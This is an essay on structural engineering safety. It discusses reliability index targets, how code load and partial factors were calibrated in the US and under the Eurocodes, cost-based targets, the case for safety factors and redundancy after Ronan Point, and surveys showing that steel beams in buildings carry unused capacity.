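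One example is a column that might punch through a concrete slab without shear reinforcement. The code's data give a coefficient of variation V of 0.137 and a bias of 1.085. With a target reliability index beta of 3.8, the safety factor is exp(0.416)/1.085 = 1.40, which matches the code. Raising the target to 4.3 would increase the factor to 1.48. Reducing V to 0.10 while keeping the target at 3.8 would lower the factor to 1.25, and the code allows such reductions when an engineer has better measurements or stricter quality control.

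### The American load factors of 1980

In the 1970s, American committees for steel, concrete and other materials were each moving toward probabilistic codes. According to NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, they risked adopting incompatible load requirements, even though most buildings combine several materials. In the summer of 1979, Ellingwood brought together three other engineers to derive one set of load factors for all these materials.

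The group first computed betas for members designed under the codes of the day, using a fifty-year reference period. For floors, typical values were 2.5 for steel beams and 2.8 for concrete beams. For roofs under snow, they were 2.9 and 3.1 respectively. Betas fell to about 2 where wind was the main load, and a steel beam designed for earthquakes had a beta of 2.0 in Boston and 1.5 in Los Angeles. The group chose targets of 3.0 for permanent load combined with floor load or snow, 2.5 with wind and 1.75 with earthquakes. These targets correspond to failure probabilities of about 0.1%, 0.6% and 4% over fifty years.

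The National Bureau of Standards study then found the factors that best fitted these targets by minimizing squared differences in the required resistance, a measure similar to the sum above. The best factor for permanent load was about 1.1, but the group used 1.2 because they doubted that engineers would accept a lower one. For floor load, the best factor was 2.10 with steel beams and between 1.61 and 1.83 with concrete beams. The group chose 1.6 for every material and let each material committee compensate through its own resistance factor. The resulting rule for floors is 1.2 times the permanent load plus 1.6 times the floor load. For representative steel beams, the new rules narrowed the range of betas from 2.1 to 3.1 down to 2.5 to 3.0.

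The national load standard adopted the factors in 1982, and NIST reported only minor changes over the following two decades. The group had kept the new designs close to the old ones overall because its members thought codes should change cautiously.

Deciding what to do about wind and earthquakes was harder. Taken literally, the targets accept a failure probability about thirty times as high for earthquakes as for floor loads. The group suspected that part of the gap was an artifact of the calculation, which left out, for example, the way cladding and neighboring members help a beam carry the wind in a storm. They therefore kept the lower betas for wind and earthquakes in the new code and asked the profession either to justify the gap or to close it.

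Anyone who calibrates a code to existing practice faces the same choice when a beta is low. The old code may have been too lenient, in which case the new one should be stricter, or the model may leave out a source of strength, in which case a stricter code would waste material. The betas alone cannot show which is true. The argument that model errors cancel out is of little help because, as Köhler notes, they cancel only if they affect all the factors under calibration in the same way.

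### The Eurocode target and its reference period

EN 1990, the first of the Eurocodes, sets a fifty-year target of 3.8 for ordinary buildings. Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder (2010), in *Safety philosophy for existing structures and partial factors for traffic loads*, list 3.3 for buildings whose failure would do little harm and 4.3 for those whose failure would do very great harm. They also report that designs governed by wind reach only about 2.8 in the ordinary class, and that, for economic reasons, codes don't raise the wind loads.

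The origin of the European figures is unclear. EN 1990 also gives a target of 4.7 for a one-year period, and Köhler could find no document explaining how it was derived. He considers it high compared with earlier codes and with the designs that the Eurocode's own factors produce. The 2002 edition bases its partial factors mainly on long experience of building. It also lists the same betas as minimum values in one annex and as targets in another. Every design must reach 3.8 if it is a minimum, but designs only need to average 3.8 if it is a target.

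The one-year and fifty-year figures agree only if failures in different years are independent. A beta of 4.7 means about 1.3 failures in a million per year, and fifty independent years at that rate give a beta of 3.8. But a structure keeps the same beams from year to year. If a beam's strength is the main uncertainty, one that survives the first year will probably survive the next forty-nine, so the fifty-year failure probability is much less than fifty times the annual one.

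The choice of reference period is also a policy choice. Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder argue on economic grounds that a building meant to last 15 years can have the same lifetime beta as one meant to last 50, because it has less time to repay an investment in safety. Its yearly risk is then more than three times as high. Because the people inside care about yearly risk, Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder also set an upper limit on it. The chance of dying in an accident in the Netherlands is about 1 in 10,000 per year, and they limit the chance of dying in a structural failure to a tenth of that. For an ordinary building, they assume that a regular occupant has a 3% chance of dying if a structural part fails, so the highest acceptable failure probability is about 3 in 10,000 per year. The Eurocode's target beta of 3.8 is roughly 200 times as strict, so this limit on individual risk can't be the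 reason for it.

For repairs to existing structures, they lower the target to 3.3. They chose 3.3 so that structures built under the older Dutch codes would pass without difficulty, which makes it another target derived from accepted practice.

The 2015 edition of the international standard ISO 2394 recommends an annual beta of 4.2 in ordinary cases. This corresponds to a failure probability of about 1.3 in 100,000 per year, ten times the Eurocode's annual value. According to Köhler, the figure comes from an economic optimization for structures with "moderate" consequences of failure and a "medium" cost of making them safer.

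### How closely the Eurocodes meet their target

In *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023) calculated how reliable designs under the new edition of the Eurocodes would be. They set up 810 design equations covering nine combinations of material and failure mode, with wind, snow or imposed load (people, furniture and stored goods) and varying shares of permanent load. They weighted the cases by how common each is, with concrete beams counting for 40% and steel beams for 17%.

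The code lets each country choose among three formats for combining loads. All of them start from factors of 1.35 on permanent load and 1.5 on variable load.

| Load format | Average beta over fifty years | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full factors on both loads | 3.74 | 0.46 |
| The more severe of two checks: full permanent factor with reduced variable load, or reduced permanent factor with full variable load | 3.51 | 0.39 |
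| The same two checks, but with no variable load in the first | 3.48 | 0.37 |

The full-factor format has the average beta closest to 3.8 but also the most scatter. Its betas range from 2.4 to 4.5, and the failure probability at the lower end is about 2,400 times that at the upper end. Köhler and colleagues advise caution about the averages because they depend on the assumed distributions. They trust the scatter more, and attribute it to applying the same factor to every variable load.

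They then recalibrated the full-factor format with a separate factor for each type of load.

| Load | Present factor | Recalibrated factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 2.35 |
| Imposed | 1.5 | 1.60 |

This cut the standard deviation from 0.46 to 0.24. Most of the remaining scatter was between materials, whose factors they had left unchanged. The snow factor is large partly because of how codes specify the load. In their model, the specified snow load is about equal to the average fifty-year maximum, while the specified imposed load is 35% above its own average maximum. The snow factor therefore has to supply more of the margin.

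The new factors would save material in heavy concrete structures, but a light roof that carries almost only snow would need up to 57% more strength. Its owners could object that such roofs are accepted practice too. The recalibration preserves the average safety of all structures, while the American group kept separate targets for different loads. Neither choice follows from the principle of matching what society accepts, because the principle doesn't specify how finely to divide structures into classes. Köhler and colleagues present their factors as preliminary.

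The second generation of Eurocodes was expected by 2026. In January 2026, Feiri and colleagues were already using the 2023 editions of EN 1990 and EN 1992-1-1. The concrete code keeps the target reliability index of 3.8 over fifty years and the partial factors of 1.5 for concrete and 1.15 for reinforcing steel.

### Targets from costs and lives saved

Rüdiger Rackwitz and others have argued that a target should be based on what safety costs and what it achieves. Like early work on structural optimization, the Rackwitz method that Köhler describes minimizes construction cost plus expected failure cost. Rackwitz's method also includes the cost of eventual replacement and discounts future costs at an interest rate. The failure probability of the design with the lowest total expected cost becomes the target for similar structures.

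Suppose a building hangs from rods like the one in the earlier example. The rods cost $30,000 at a beta of 3.0, and the building's failure would cost $10 million. If we ignore interest and replacement, raising beta to 3.8 takes 16% more steel, or about $4,900, and lowers the expected loss by $12,800, so it is worthwhile. Raising beta again to 4.3 costs another $3,500 but lowers the expected loss by only $640. If failure cost $100 million, the second increase would be worthwhile too. The right target therefore depends on the building, and a single value of 3.8 will be too strict for some structures and too lenient for others.

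The cheapest design may leave people at risk whom society could protect at a reasonable price. The marginal life-saving cost principle requires further safety measures as long as each additional life saved costs less than society is willing to pay. ISO 2394 uses the Life Quality Index to estimate this amount from national income and life expectancy. Köhler's figures are about $3.5 million for Norway, $2.8 million for the United States and $48,000 for Mali, with future costs discounted at 3% a year. He stresses that they describe spending on small reductions in risk and do not put a price on any person's life.

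If a failure of the example building would kill ten people, raising the reliability index from 3.0 to 3.8 costs about $380,000 per life saved, and raising it further to 4.3 costs about $5.5 million. The principle would require only the first step in Norway and the United States, and neither step in Mali. A code writer who copies accepted practice never has to defend such a result in public, though the existing code also implicitly puts a price on safety.

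The economic approach can withstand the objection that failure probabilities are conventions, because an engineer looking for the cheapest design needs to know how much the failure probability falls as the structure gets stronger, not its absolute level. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a gross design error that would bring the building down however thick its rods are, the true failure probability rises by nearly the same amount at every thickness, so the best thickness hardly changes. The argument fails if thicker rods also protect against the error, because the calculation then undervalues the extra steel.

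Code writers can still object that the cost of failure is hard to estimate. Köhler describes one method that estimates this cost from existing codes, by assuming that current practice is optimal on average and calculating what failure must then cost. An economic target derived this way depends on accepted practice as much as one set by backward calibration. The ISO value has a related weakness, because the standard does not clearly define a "medium" cost of safety.

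### Past waste and past luck

The most serious objection to backward calibration is that it copies past mistakes. For example, British engineers may have wasted reinforcing steel by using too high a safety factor. Teichgräber reports that the factor was 2.0 in the early twentieth century. In 1939, the British Standards Institution lowered it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension because steel was in short supply. After the war, engineers judged the lower factors reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both. A committee that had calibrated a new code to the practice of 1938 would have reproduced the factor of 2.0 and had no reason to question it.

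The good record of accepted practice may also be due to luck. A roof with a beta of 2.4, the lowest value in the Eurocode study, has a 0.8% probability of failure over fifty years. If a town has 100 such roofs and they fail independently, there is a 44% chance that none will fall in that time. If none did, the townspeople would be accepting a risk they had never seen. According to NIST, several disasters around 1970, including the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, exposed deficiencies in the building codes of the time. The American group nevertheless set its earthquake target from designs made under the codes in use in 1979.

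Defenders of calibration reply that codes change with experience. Committees raise factors after collapses and are more willing to lower them after long periods without trouble, so a mature code reflects much evidence that no model includes. This argument is most convincing for common structures that change slowly. NIST itself warns that codes based solely on experience work poorly when designs and technologies change fast, and a new kind of structure has no accepted practice to copy.

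Backward calibration is better at making structures equally safe than at deciding how safe they should be. Together, the two rods became safer with almost no extra steel, and any reasonable target would have allowed that gain. Whether the common level should be 3.8 or 3.3 depends on costs and lives, and agreement with the old code doesn't settle it. Köhler proposes dropping the target and choosing the partial factors that minimize the total expected cost over all the structures a code governs. A roof that is cheap to strengthen could then be safer than one that is expensive to strengthen, but committees would have to state what they think a collapse costs.

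## The case for keeping safety factors

Designing to a probability limit and matching accepted practice both depend on a computed failure probability. Defenders of safety factors want a structure to have extra strength even if its computed failure probability is already low enough. Engineers used these factors long before they could compute failure probabilities. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) traces the term to an 1858 book by William Rankine. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for members in tension.

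### Dangers without a meaningful probability

Hansson's argument starts from the distinction in decision theory between risk and uncertainty. People decide under risk when they know the probabilities of the outcomes, as at a roulette table, and under uncertainty when they don't know the probabilities well enough or don't know all the possible outcomes. Design always involves some uncertainty in this sense. For example, drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later, and nobody could have given a meaningful probability for that reaction before the brakes were in use.

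*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the safety literature and sorts them into four classes. Inherently safe design removes a hazard, for instance by using fireproof materials. Safety reserves include safety factors. Safe-fail measures let something fail without harm, such as a handle that stops the train when the driver lets go. Procedural safeguards include training and inspection. Möller and Hansson argue that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps to explain these practices. For example, a railway can fit the handle without estimating how often drivers fall asleep.

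Doorn and Hansson find probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures. Both tasks are mostly comparisons. If better welds would halve the computed failure probability and thicker plates would lower it by a tenth, the welds are the better choice even if all the figures are too high by the same factor. But Doorn and Hansson object to treating a computed failure probability as objective, because in most applications too much is uncertain. They consider safety factors indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probability.

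Even ordinary scatter in loads and strengths is hard to model, because there are often too few test data to show which distribution is right. Suppose one engineer models the load on the steel rod from the earlier sections with a gamma distribution and another uses a lognormal one, both with a mean of 100 kN and a standard deviation of 20 kN. The chance that the load exceeds 120 kN is nearly the same, at 15.7% for the gamma and 15.4% for the lognormal. But the chance that it exceeds 200 kN is 3.5 in 100,000 for the gamma and 16 in 100,000 for the lognormal. Design depends on these rare loads, and a few decades of measurements can't show which figure is right.

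Hansson's main example is a ship that its builder believes to be unsinkable. According to a probabilistic analysis, the chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong.

A probabilist could reach the same conclusion by including that possibility. Suppose the computed chance of sinking is 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis missed something that raises the chance of sinking to 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, and the cost per life saved falls from $1 billion to $100,000. Hansson doubts that a calculation can accurately allow for its own errors, so he would reply that the 1 in 1,000 is a guess. But the guess doesn't need to be accurate, because even at 1 in 10,000 the lifeboats would cost about $1 million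 per life saved, which is below the $3.5 million that Köhler gives for Norway.

The lifeboat argument also sets no limit on reserve, because an engineer could use it to justify a second set of lifeboats. Hansson, in *Safety Factors*, accepts that engineers must balance the danger of too little reserve against the cost of reserve that nobody uses. Uncertainty is a reason to have some reserve, but it doesn't determine whether the safety factor should be 1.5 or 2.

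### What extra strength protects against

Hansson lists five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to cover: higher loads than foreseen, worse material than foreseen, imperfect theory of a failure mechanism, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can often describe the variation in loads and materials with probability distributions, but Hansson considers the other three sources hard to treat this way. Much of his case for safety factors rests on these three, although extra strength does not protect equally well against all five.

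The margin protects well against high loads. The rod with a mean resistance of 210 kN has a better than 99% chance of holding 160 kN, which is three standard deviations above the mean load. The margin also helps against poor material. If the steel is 30% weaker than the engineer assumed, the chance of failure within fifty years rises from 7 in 100,000 to about 3%, which is far too high for a new design but still means that most such rods would survive.

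Extra strength makes up for some errors in theory but not others. If the rod carries 30% more load than the theory predicts, its failure probability is about 0.8%. But suppose an engineer expects a slender column to fail by crushing, when it will actually buckle sideways. The buckling load depends on the column's stiffness and length, so steel twice as strong would not raise it. Doubling the cross-sectional area of a solid round column would quadruple it. The same safety factor against crushing can therefore give very different protection against buckling.

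Whether a safety factor protects against an unknown failure mechanism depends largely on luck. A thicker rod lasts longer if it rusts unexpectedly, but thick steel is more prone to brittle fracture than thin steel.

Safety factors can absorb small human errors, such as a hole drilled slightly too large. Calgaro (2011), who chaired the committee responsible for the Eurocodes, wrote in *Safety philosophy of Eurocodes* that the factors are not intended to cover gross errors, and asked where the boundary between small and gross errors lies. If a builder leaves out one of two rods that share a load, the mean load on the other doubles to 200 kN, and its chance of failing within fifty years is about 41%. If a designer misplaces a decimal point and the rod has a tenth of the intended strength, it will almost certainly break. Thorburn and MacArthur held that adjusting partial factors affects economy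 and serviceability, and that too much emphasis on them hides the greatest risk to the public, which is gross errors in design or construction.

Doorn and Hansson's claim therefore holds for moderate surprises, including those whose probability nobody can estimate. The rod can carry an unexpected 30% extra load, whatever causes it. But a larger safety factor is often the wrong remedy for gross errors and unfamiliar kinds of failure.

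### The probabilists' replies

One reply is that a safety factor has no fixed meaning. *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*, a report for NASA by Elishakoff (2001), lists four ways to define it when load and strength are random. One is the ratio of mean strength to mean load, which is 2.1 for the rod. Another, which Birger proposed in 1970, is the value that the ratio of strength to load has a chosen small probability of falling below. If that probability is 1%, the same rod has a factor of 1.32.

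Even when nothing is random, the safety factor can be ambiguous unless the engineer specifies which load might grow. Elishakoff considers a tube 3 m long that carries a compressive force of 100 kN and a bending moment of 2 kN·m, and fails when its stress reaches 300 N/mm². The compressive force also increases the bending, so stress rises faster than load. If both loads grow together, the tube fails when they reach 1.85 times their present values. If only the compressive force grows, the factor is 2.52, and if only the moment grows, it is 3.37. Dividing the failure stress by the present stress gives a fourth value, about 2.2.

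Another reply is that equal safety factors don't provide equal safety, as the mooring chains in two seas showed. Elishakoff gives an extreme case with a factor of 2, meaning that the mean strength is twice the mean load. The strength is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, while the load is exponentially distributed, so its standard deviation equals its mean. The reliability is only 0.862, so about one structure in seven fails. With the rod's normally distributed load, the same factor gives a failure probability of about 20 in 100,000.

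Probabilists also point out that they can calculate the right factor. Let Vᵣ and Vₛ be the standard deviations of resistance and load, each divided by its mean. If both are normal and independent, Elishakoff's equations give the factor on the means as

factor = [1 + beta × √(Vᵣ² + Vₛ² − beta² Vᵣ² Vₛ²)] / (1 − beta² Vᵣ²)

For the rod, with a beta of 3.8, a Vᵣ of 0.1 and a Vₛ of 0.2, this gives 2.10, as before.

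As the safety factor grows, the formula's beta approaches 1/Vᵣ but never reaches it. If the strength has a standard deviation of 30% of its mean, beta stays below 3.33, and adding steel cannot raise it to a target of 3.8. This is because a normal distribution with that much scatter gives the rod a 4 in 10,000 chance of negative strength, however thick it is. No real rod has negative strength, so the limit comes from the choice of distribution. With another distribution for strength, Elishakoff obtained factors below 1, which would make the structure weaker than its load. He concluded that adding probabilities to a problem that had none is not always advisable.

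These results support using probabilities to choose factors, but they don't fully resolve Hansson's objection. A factor calculated from the scatter in load and strength contains no allowance for anything else. If a committee derives a factor of 2.1 from a beta of 3.8, the whole margin is already needed for the variation the model includes, and a defender of safety factors would want more. The probabilist can fairly object that Hansson's argument doesn't specify how much more.

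Elishakoff concluded that safety factors and reliability "can peacefully coexist", provided that reliability determines the factors' values. Verhaeghe and Elishakoff (2013), in *Reliability based bridging of the gap between system's safety factors*, applied this to structures that can bend too far, yield or buckle, and related the factors for these failure modes by requiring the same reliability against each. This rule is simple, but it makes little sense if bending too far is only a nuisance while buckling brings the structure down.

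In other work Elishakoff was more open to methods without probabilities. *Essay on reliability index, probabilistic interpretation of safety factor, and convex models* (Elishakoff, 1991) found that the computed reliability of a model structure was highly sensitive, and analyzed the same structure with a convex model. A convex model sets bounds on the uncertain quantities, and the engineer designs for the worst combination within them. If the rod's load could reach 160 kN and its strength could be 30% below the mean, the rod would need a mean resistance of 160/0.7, or 229 kN. The engineer has to choose the bounds instead of a distribution, and the rod's safety isn't guaranteed beyond them.

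Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, offer a more modest defense. They regard a safety factor as a method for making decisions with incomplete data, not as the standard that makes a decision right. Engineers use such rules partly because they are simple and partly because decisions often can't wait. On this view, probabilists can criticize a particular factor and replace it with a better one without giving up safety factors.

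### The aircraft factor of 1.5

Aviation still uses a fixed safety factor. The US airworthiness rules for airliners define the limit load as the greatest load expected in service. The structure must carry this load without harmful permanent deformation and, in general, carry 1.5 times the limit load for at least three seconds without failing. A designer can't normally use a low computed failure probability to justify a smaller factor.

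The good safety record of airliners is weak evidence for the safety factor, which provides only part of their safety, according to the estimate by Acar, Kale and Haftka. Manufacturers also test parts and whole structures, and design them so that inspectors can find damage before it becomes dangerous. Those measures may also make up for a factor that suits some loads better than others.

### Margin, redundancy and checking

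Engineers protect a structure in three ways that discussions of safety factors often fail to distinguish. Margin is strength beyond what the expected load requires. Redundancy is another path for the load if a member fails. Checking is any step that finds errors or damage, from reviewing the calculations to inspecting the finished structure. The table compares them for a platform hung from several steel rods.

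| Threat | Margin | Redundancy | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load 30% above the estimate | Usually enough | Helps little if all rods are overloaded | Finds it only if someone measures the load |
| Weak batch of steel | Helps if the shortfall is moderate | Helps little if all rods come from the batch | Tests can find it |
| Explosion that destroys one rod | Does not save that rod | Helps if the other rods can carry its load | Does not help |
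| Misplaced decimal point | Rarely enough | Does not help if it affects every rod | A second calculation can find it |
| Unexpected rust | Delays failure | Helps if some rods stay sound | Inspection can find it |

Redundancy also needs margin, because when one member fails, the others must carry its load. Suppose the platform hangs from the single rod of the earlier examples. Replacing it with four thinner rods of the same total strength takes no more steel and keeps the factor at 2.1. The platform falls if an accident destroys the single rod, but if it destroys one of the four and the other three share the load evenly, they have a combined mean resistance of 158 kN. Even if the strengths of these three vary together, their failure probability over the next fifty years is only about 1.2%. That is too high to accept permanently, but it gives the owner time for a repair.

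### Ronan Point and disproportionate collapse

On 16 May 1968, a resident on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a new 22-story block of flats in London, lit her stove and set off a gas explosion that blew out load-bearing wall panels at one corner. The flats above lost their support and fell, and the falling concrete brought down most of the corner below. Four people died, but the resident survived. The builders had assembled the block from prefabricated concrete panels, and nothing else in the structure could carry the floors above once those walls had gone.

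Engineers call this disproportionate collapse, because the damage was far greater than its cause. In 1970 Britain changed its building regulations for blocks of five or more stories. Designers had to either show that removing any one load-bearing member would cause only limited damage, or make any member that failed this test strong enough to withstand a pressure of 34 kN/m², about 3.5 tonnes on every square meter. The first option requires redundancy, and the second requires margin against a specified accident.

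The Eurocodes contain a broader version of the rule. According to Calgaro, EN 1990 requires that explosions, impacts and the consequences of human errors not damage a structure out of proportion to the cause. He finds this requirement hard to interpret, especially for human errors. For buildings whose failure would have very serious consequences, the Eurocodes also call for a systematic risk assessment of both foreseeable and unforeseeable hazards.

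Calgaro distinguishes robustness from strength. A building that depends on a single cantilever, a beam fixed at only one end, isn't robust, however strong the beam is. The beam might carry every load in the calculations and still fail because of a terrorist attack or an undiscovered form of brittle fracture.

Vrouwenvelder explains why robustness can help against hazards that a reliability analysis has overlooked. An event first causes local damage, and the damage then may or may not spread. In the simplest case,

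probability of collapse = probability of local damage × probability that the damage spreads

An engineer can lower the probability that local damage leads to collapse without knowing how likely the damage is. If a structure can lose any column safely, it matters less whether a truck or an explosion might destroy one. Vrouwenvelder thinks truly unknown hazards are very rare, and worries more about those that designers forget or underestimate. He adds that a reasonable estimate of the initial damage could bring robustness back into structural optimization. Without such an estimate, the engineer can't calculate how much a second load path is worth.

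Redundancy works best when the members don't fail for the same reason. Hansson's example is Sweden's planned nuclear waste repository, in which copper canisters of waste are surrounded by clay and buried deep in rock. Ordinary probabilistic standards would not require all these barriers. But because the barriers are made of different materials, a process that unexpectedly damages copper may leave the clay and rock intact. Four rods from one batch of steel offer much less of this protection.

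Ordinary partial factors check one member at a time and take little account of redundancy. Teichgräber (2023), in *Redundancy effects in partial safety factor design*, proposes an additional factor that increases the resistance credited to highly redundant structures and reduces it for those with little redundancy. He derives it from a model in which several members share a load and the remaining members carry it when one breaks. The factor could make designs more consistent, but a designer who uses it to make members thinner gives up some of the reserve against damage outside the model. Hansson uses the *Titanic* to warn against a similar trade-off. Its watertight compartments led people to think it unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

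### Why reliability calculations still need checking

Reliability calculations usually leave out design errors and bad workmanship, so they rest on the assumptions that the builder installed every rod and that the engineer chose the right formula. Quality assurance is meant to make these assumptions true through independent reviews, material tests and site supervision.

Vrouwenvelder lists errors in design, materials and construction among the hazards that engineers can foresee, along with misuse, poor maintenance and miscommunication. Researchers have methods for estimating the probability of human error, but in 2014 he thought they were still far from connecting these meaningfully with structural reliability analysis. Designers had treated quality assurance and reliability analysis separately. An engineer could therefore learn little from a computed beta of 3.8 about how carefully anyone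 had checked the drawings, and could not simply use good checking to justify a lower beta.

Inspection results are easier to include in the calculation. Engineers can update the failure probability after measuring a crack, but they have to allow for cracks that the inspector missed and for errors in measuring the ones found. In Vrouwenvelder's example, an inspection for fatigue cracks after ten years first raises the reliability index because it reduces uncertainty. But the measured crack is worse than expected, so the index later falls below its original forecast, which gives the owner a reason to repair the structure earlier.

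Vrouwenvelder calls loading the finished structure the ultimate test. If someone briefly hangs 170 kN on the rod, the rod has a 3% chance of breaking. If it holds without damage, its failure probability over fifty years falls from 7 in 100,000 to about 0.6 in 100,000. The test can also reveal a misplaced decimal point or the wrong grade of steel, even if nobody thought to include these errors in the calculation. It can't reveal rust that starts later, and Vrouwenvelder advises engineers to consider what remains uncertain after such a test.

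Calgaro warns that a small design office is not robust if the same person checks every calculation, because that person may have misunderstood the code and so miss the errors that result. Major projects often have panels of experts, but he describes low fees, short schedules and inexperienced workers elsewhere in the industry. He doubts that better partial factors or probabilistic methods would do much to solve these problems, and puts more hope in education and in reorganizing the construction industry.

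## Whether designs end up at the reliability limit

Safety factors and second load paths give a structure more strength than it needs to meet a reliability target. An RBDO optimizer removes this extra strength wherever it can. Most real structures have never been optimized this way, and surveys of steel buildings have found a lot of unused strength.

### Why the lightest design has nothing to spare

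The lightest rod in the earlier example had exactly the permitted failure probability, because any safer rod could lose a little steel and still be acceptable. The same argument applies to any structure with a dimension that the designer can reduce slightly, as long as the reduction lowers the cost and raises the failure probability only a little. It doesn't apply if the dimension can't change smoothly, if another requirement prevents the reduction, or if using less material doesn't lower the cost.

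Designs often miss the reliability limit because parts come in fixed sizes. The rod needs a diameter of about 30 mm to reach a beta of 3.8. If the supplier sells only 28 mm and 32 mm rods, the designer has to use the 32 mm rod, because the 28 mm rod has a beta of only 3.1. The 32 mm rod has a mean resistance of 241 kN and a beta of 4.5, so it is about 22 times less likely to fail than the target allows. A limit on stretching can have a larger effect. If the rod is 3 m long and may stretch by no more than 1.5 mm under the mean load, it needs a cross-section of about 950 mm², which gives a beta of 5.3, and the limit on failure probability no longer affects the design.

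The extra labor for a lighter beam can also cost more than the steel it saves. If the lighter beam saves $40 of steel but adds $60 of drawing, ordering and fabrication work, an optimizer that minimizes total cost would keep the heavier beam, while one that minimizes weight would replace it.

When a design has several reliability limits, the argument shows only that the best design meets at least one of them exactly. In *Cutting the Double Loop*, del Rosario, Fenrich and Iaccarino (2018) optimized a cantilever beam that could fail by overstress or by bending too far, and limited the probability of each failure to 0.135%. When they estimated the material properties from 1,000 tests, their designs had an average failure probability of 0.135% for stress, which is at the limit, and 0.074% for bending, which is below it. The stress limit therefore determined the size of the beam.

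### Published optima

Byun and colleagues published results that allow a more thorough check. They optimized their bar-supported beam, ten-member truss and electrical substation under three limits each. The table gives each design's failure probability as a percentage of its limit.

| Limit | Beam and bar | Truss | Substation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.8% | 90.2% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 98.6% |
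| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

Eight of the nine designs are within 3% of their reliability limits. The truss under the loosest limit is the exception, probably because the search stopped at a design that small changes could no longer improve.

These percentages refer to the buffered failure probability, which also counts near-failures. The ordinary failure probabilities are all less than half the limit, but only because the buffered definition is stricter.

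Some parts of these designs did stop at other constraints. The truss had four groups of members, whose cross-sections could range from 1 to 2 units. Under the limit of 1 in 1,000, two groups ended at the minimum size, and the optimizer trimmed the other two until the truss as a whole was close to that limit. A minimum size for some members therefore doesn't guarantee any reserve in the whole structure.

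Tightening the beam's reliability limit from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 raised its cost by 18%, and tightening it to 1 in 10,000 added another 13%. Making the beam more reliable than the limit required would also have raised its cost, so the optimizer stopped at the limit. All these designs are numerical examples that nobody has built.

### How much of their capacity real beams use

In ordinary building design, engineers check each member against a calibrated code. The utilization ratio is the demand on a member divided by the greatest demand the code allows. If engineers made every beam as small as the code allows, the ratios would all be close to 1.

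Moynihan and Allwood (2014), in *Utilization of structural steel in buildings*, calculated the ratios for 10,130 beams in 23 buildings, using designs from three leading British engineering firms. For each beam they checked criteria such as bending, shear, buckling and deflection, and took the highest ratio. The average was 0.40. It rose to 0.54 when they weighted the beams by mass, because heavy beams were closer to their limits than light ones. About 39% of the beams had a ratio of 0.2 or less, and only 18% had one above 0.8.

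Moynihan and Allwood excluded 2,657 beams, most of them because their ratios were above 1. They assumed that the engineers had later replaced these beams with stronger ones. Including the replacements would probably have raised the average, since an engineer who corrects an overloaded beam may well choose one that is only just strong enough.

In *Regularity and optimisation practice in steel structural frames in real design cases*, Dunant, Drewniok and colleagues (2018) recalculated the floor beams of 27 British building designs and found that 36% of the steel was unused. They got this figure by multiplying each beam's mass by the unused share of its capacity and adding up the results. The most common utilisation ratios (the share of capacity used) were just below 0.8, and the number of beams dropped sharply above that value.

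A third study, by Michał Drewniok, Jamie Campbell and John Orr, estimated that using the lightest suitable section for each floor beam would save 26.5% of the steel, according to the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *The Lightest Beam Method*. Their sample and that of Dunant and colleagues each had 30 cases, 27 of them real British buildings, and Drewniok worked on both studies. The samples probably overlap, so the two results may not be independent.

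Unused capacity overstates how much steel could be saved. Moynihan and Allwood assumed that the steel a beam needs is proportional to its utilization, but they noted that a deeper beam can have twice the bending strength without twice the mass. If an engineer shrinks a solid beam's width and depth by the same proportion, its bending strength falls faster than its mass. Raising such a beam's utilization from 0.54 to 1 this way would save about 34% of its steel, not the 46% that proportionality implies.

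All three studies are limited to steel frames in one country. They all found that the code isn't an active constraint for most beams, although most buildings have some beams near the limit. The most efficient building in Moynihan and Allwood's sample had an average ratio of 0.90. Its engineer reported having time to design thoroughly and facing no late changes.

### Why engineers leave steel unused

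Standard section sizes explain only a small part of the surplus. Moynihan and Allwood found that a typical beam section has 85% of the capacity of the next size up. An engineer who always chose the smallest adequate section would therefore reach ratios between about 0.85 and 1. Moynihan and Allwood put the achievable average at 0.9, allowing for the slightly larger steps between column sections.

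Vibration matters more, because people find a floor uncomfortable if it shakes when they walk on it, and making it stiff enough often takes more steel than making it strong enough. Drewniok, Campbell and Orr found that serviceability limits, such as those on vibration and deflection, determined the size of half the beams even after they had chosen the lightest sections. Relaxing the usual minimum natural frequency from 4 to 3 Hz and assuming an average yield strength for the steel would raise the saving from 26.5% to a third. Assuming an average strength would probably use up some of the safety margin, since codes normally start from a strength that steel seldom falls below.

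Vibration doesn't fully explain the low ratios in the earlier survey. Moynihan and Allwood didn't include it in their calculations, so the true ratios of some beams were higher than they reported. But the three buildings in which vibration governed large areas had above-average ratios even with vibration left out.

Moynihan and Allwood mainly blamed the cost of labor. In Britain, fabrication labor cost about as much as the steel in 1960 and 2.88 times as much in 1990. Engineers can save labor by choosing one section for the most heavily loaded beam and repeating it across the floor, a practice called rationalization. The five most common sections typically accounted for 78% of the beams in a building. Some engineers confirmed in interviews that they repeated sections to make ordering cheaper or construction faster.

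Dunant and colleagues disagreed. They reasoned that if rationalization were the cause, buildings with more regular designs should have less unused steel, because a repeated section would suit more of the beams. They tried four measures of regularity and found no correlation with utilization. Utilization also did not depend on a building's cost per square meter, and fabricators told them that discounts for ordering many identical sections were small. They concluded that engineers keep utilization below 0.8 to protect themselves against requirements changing during design.

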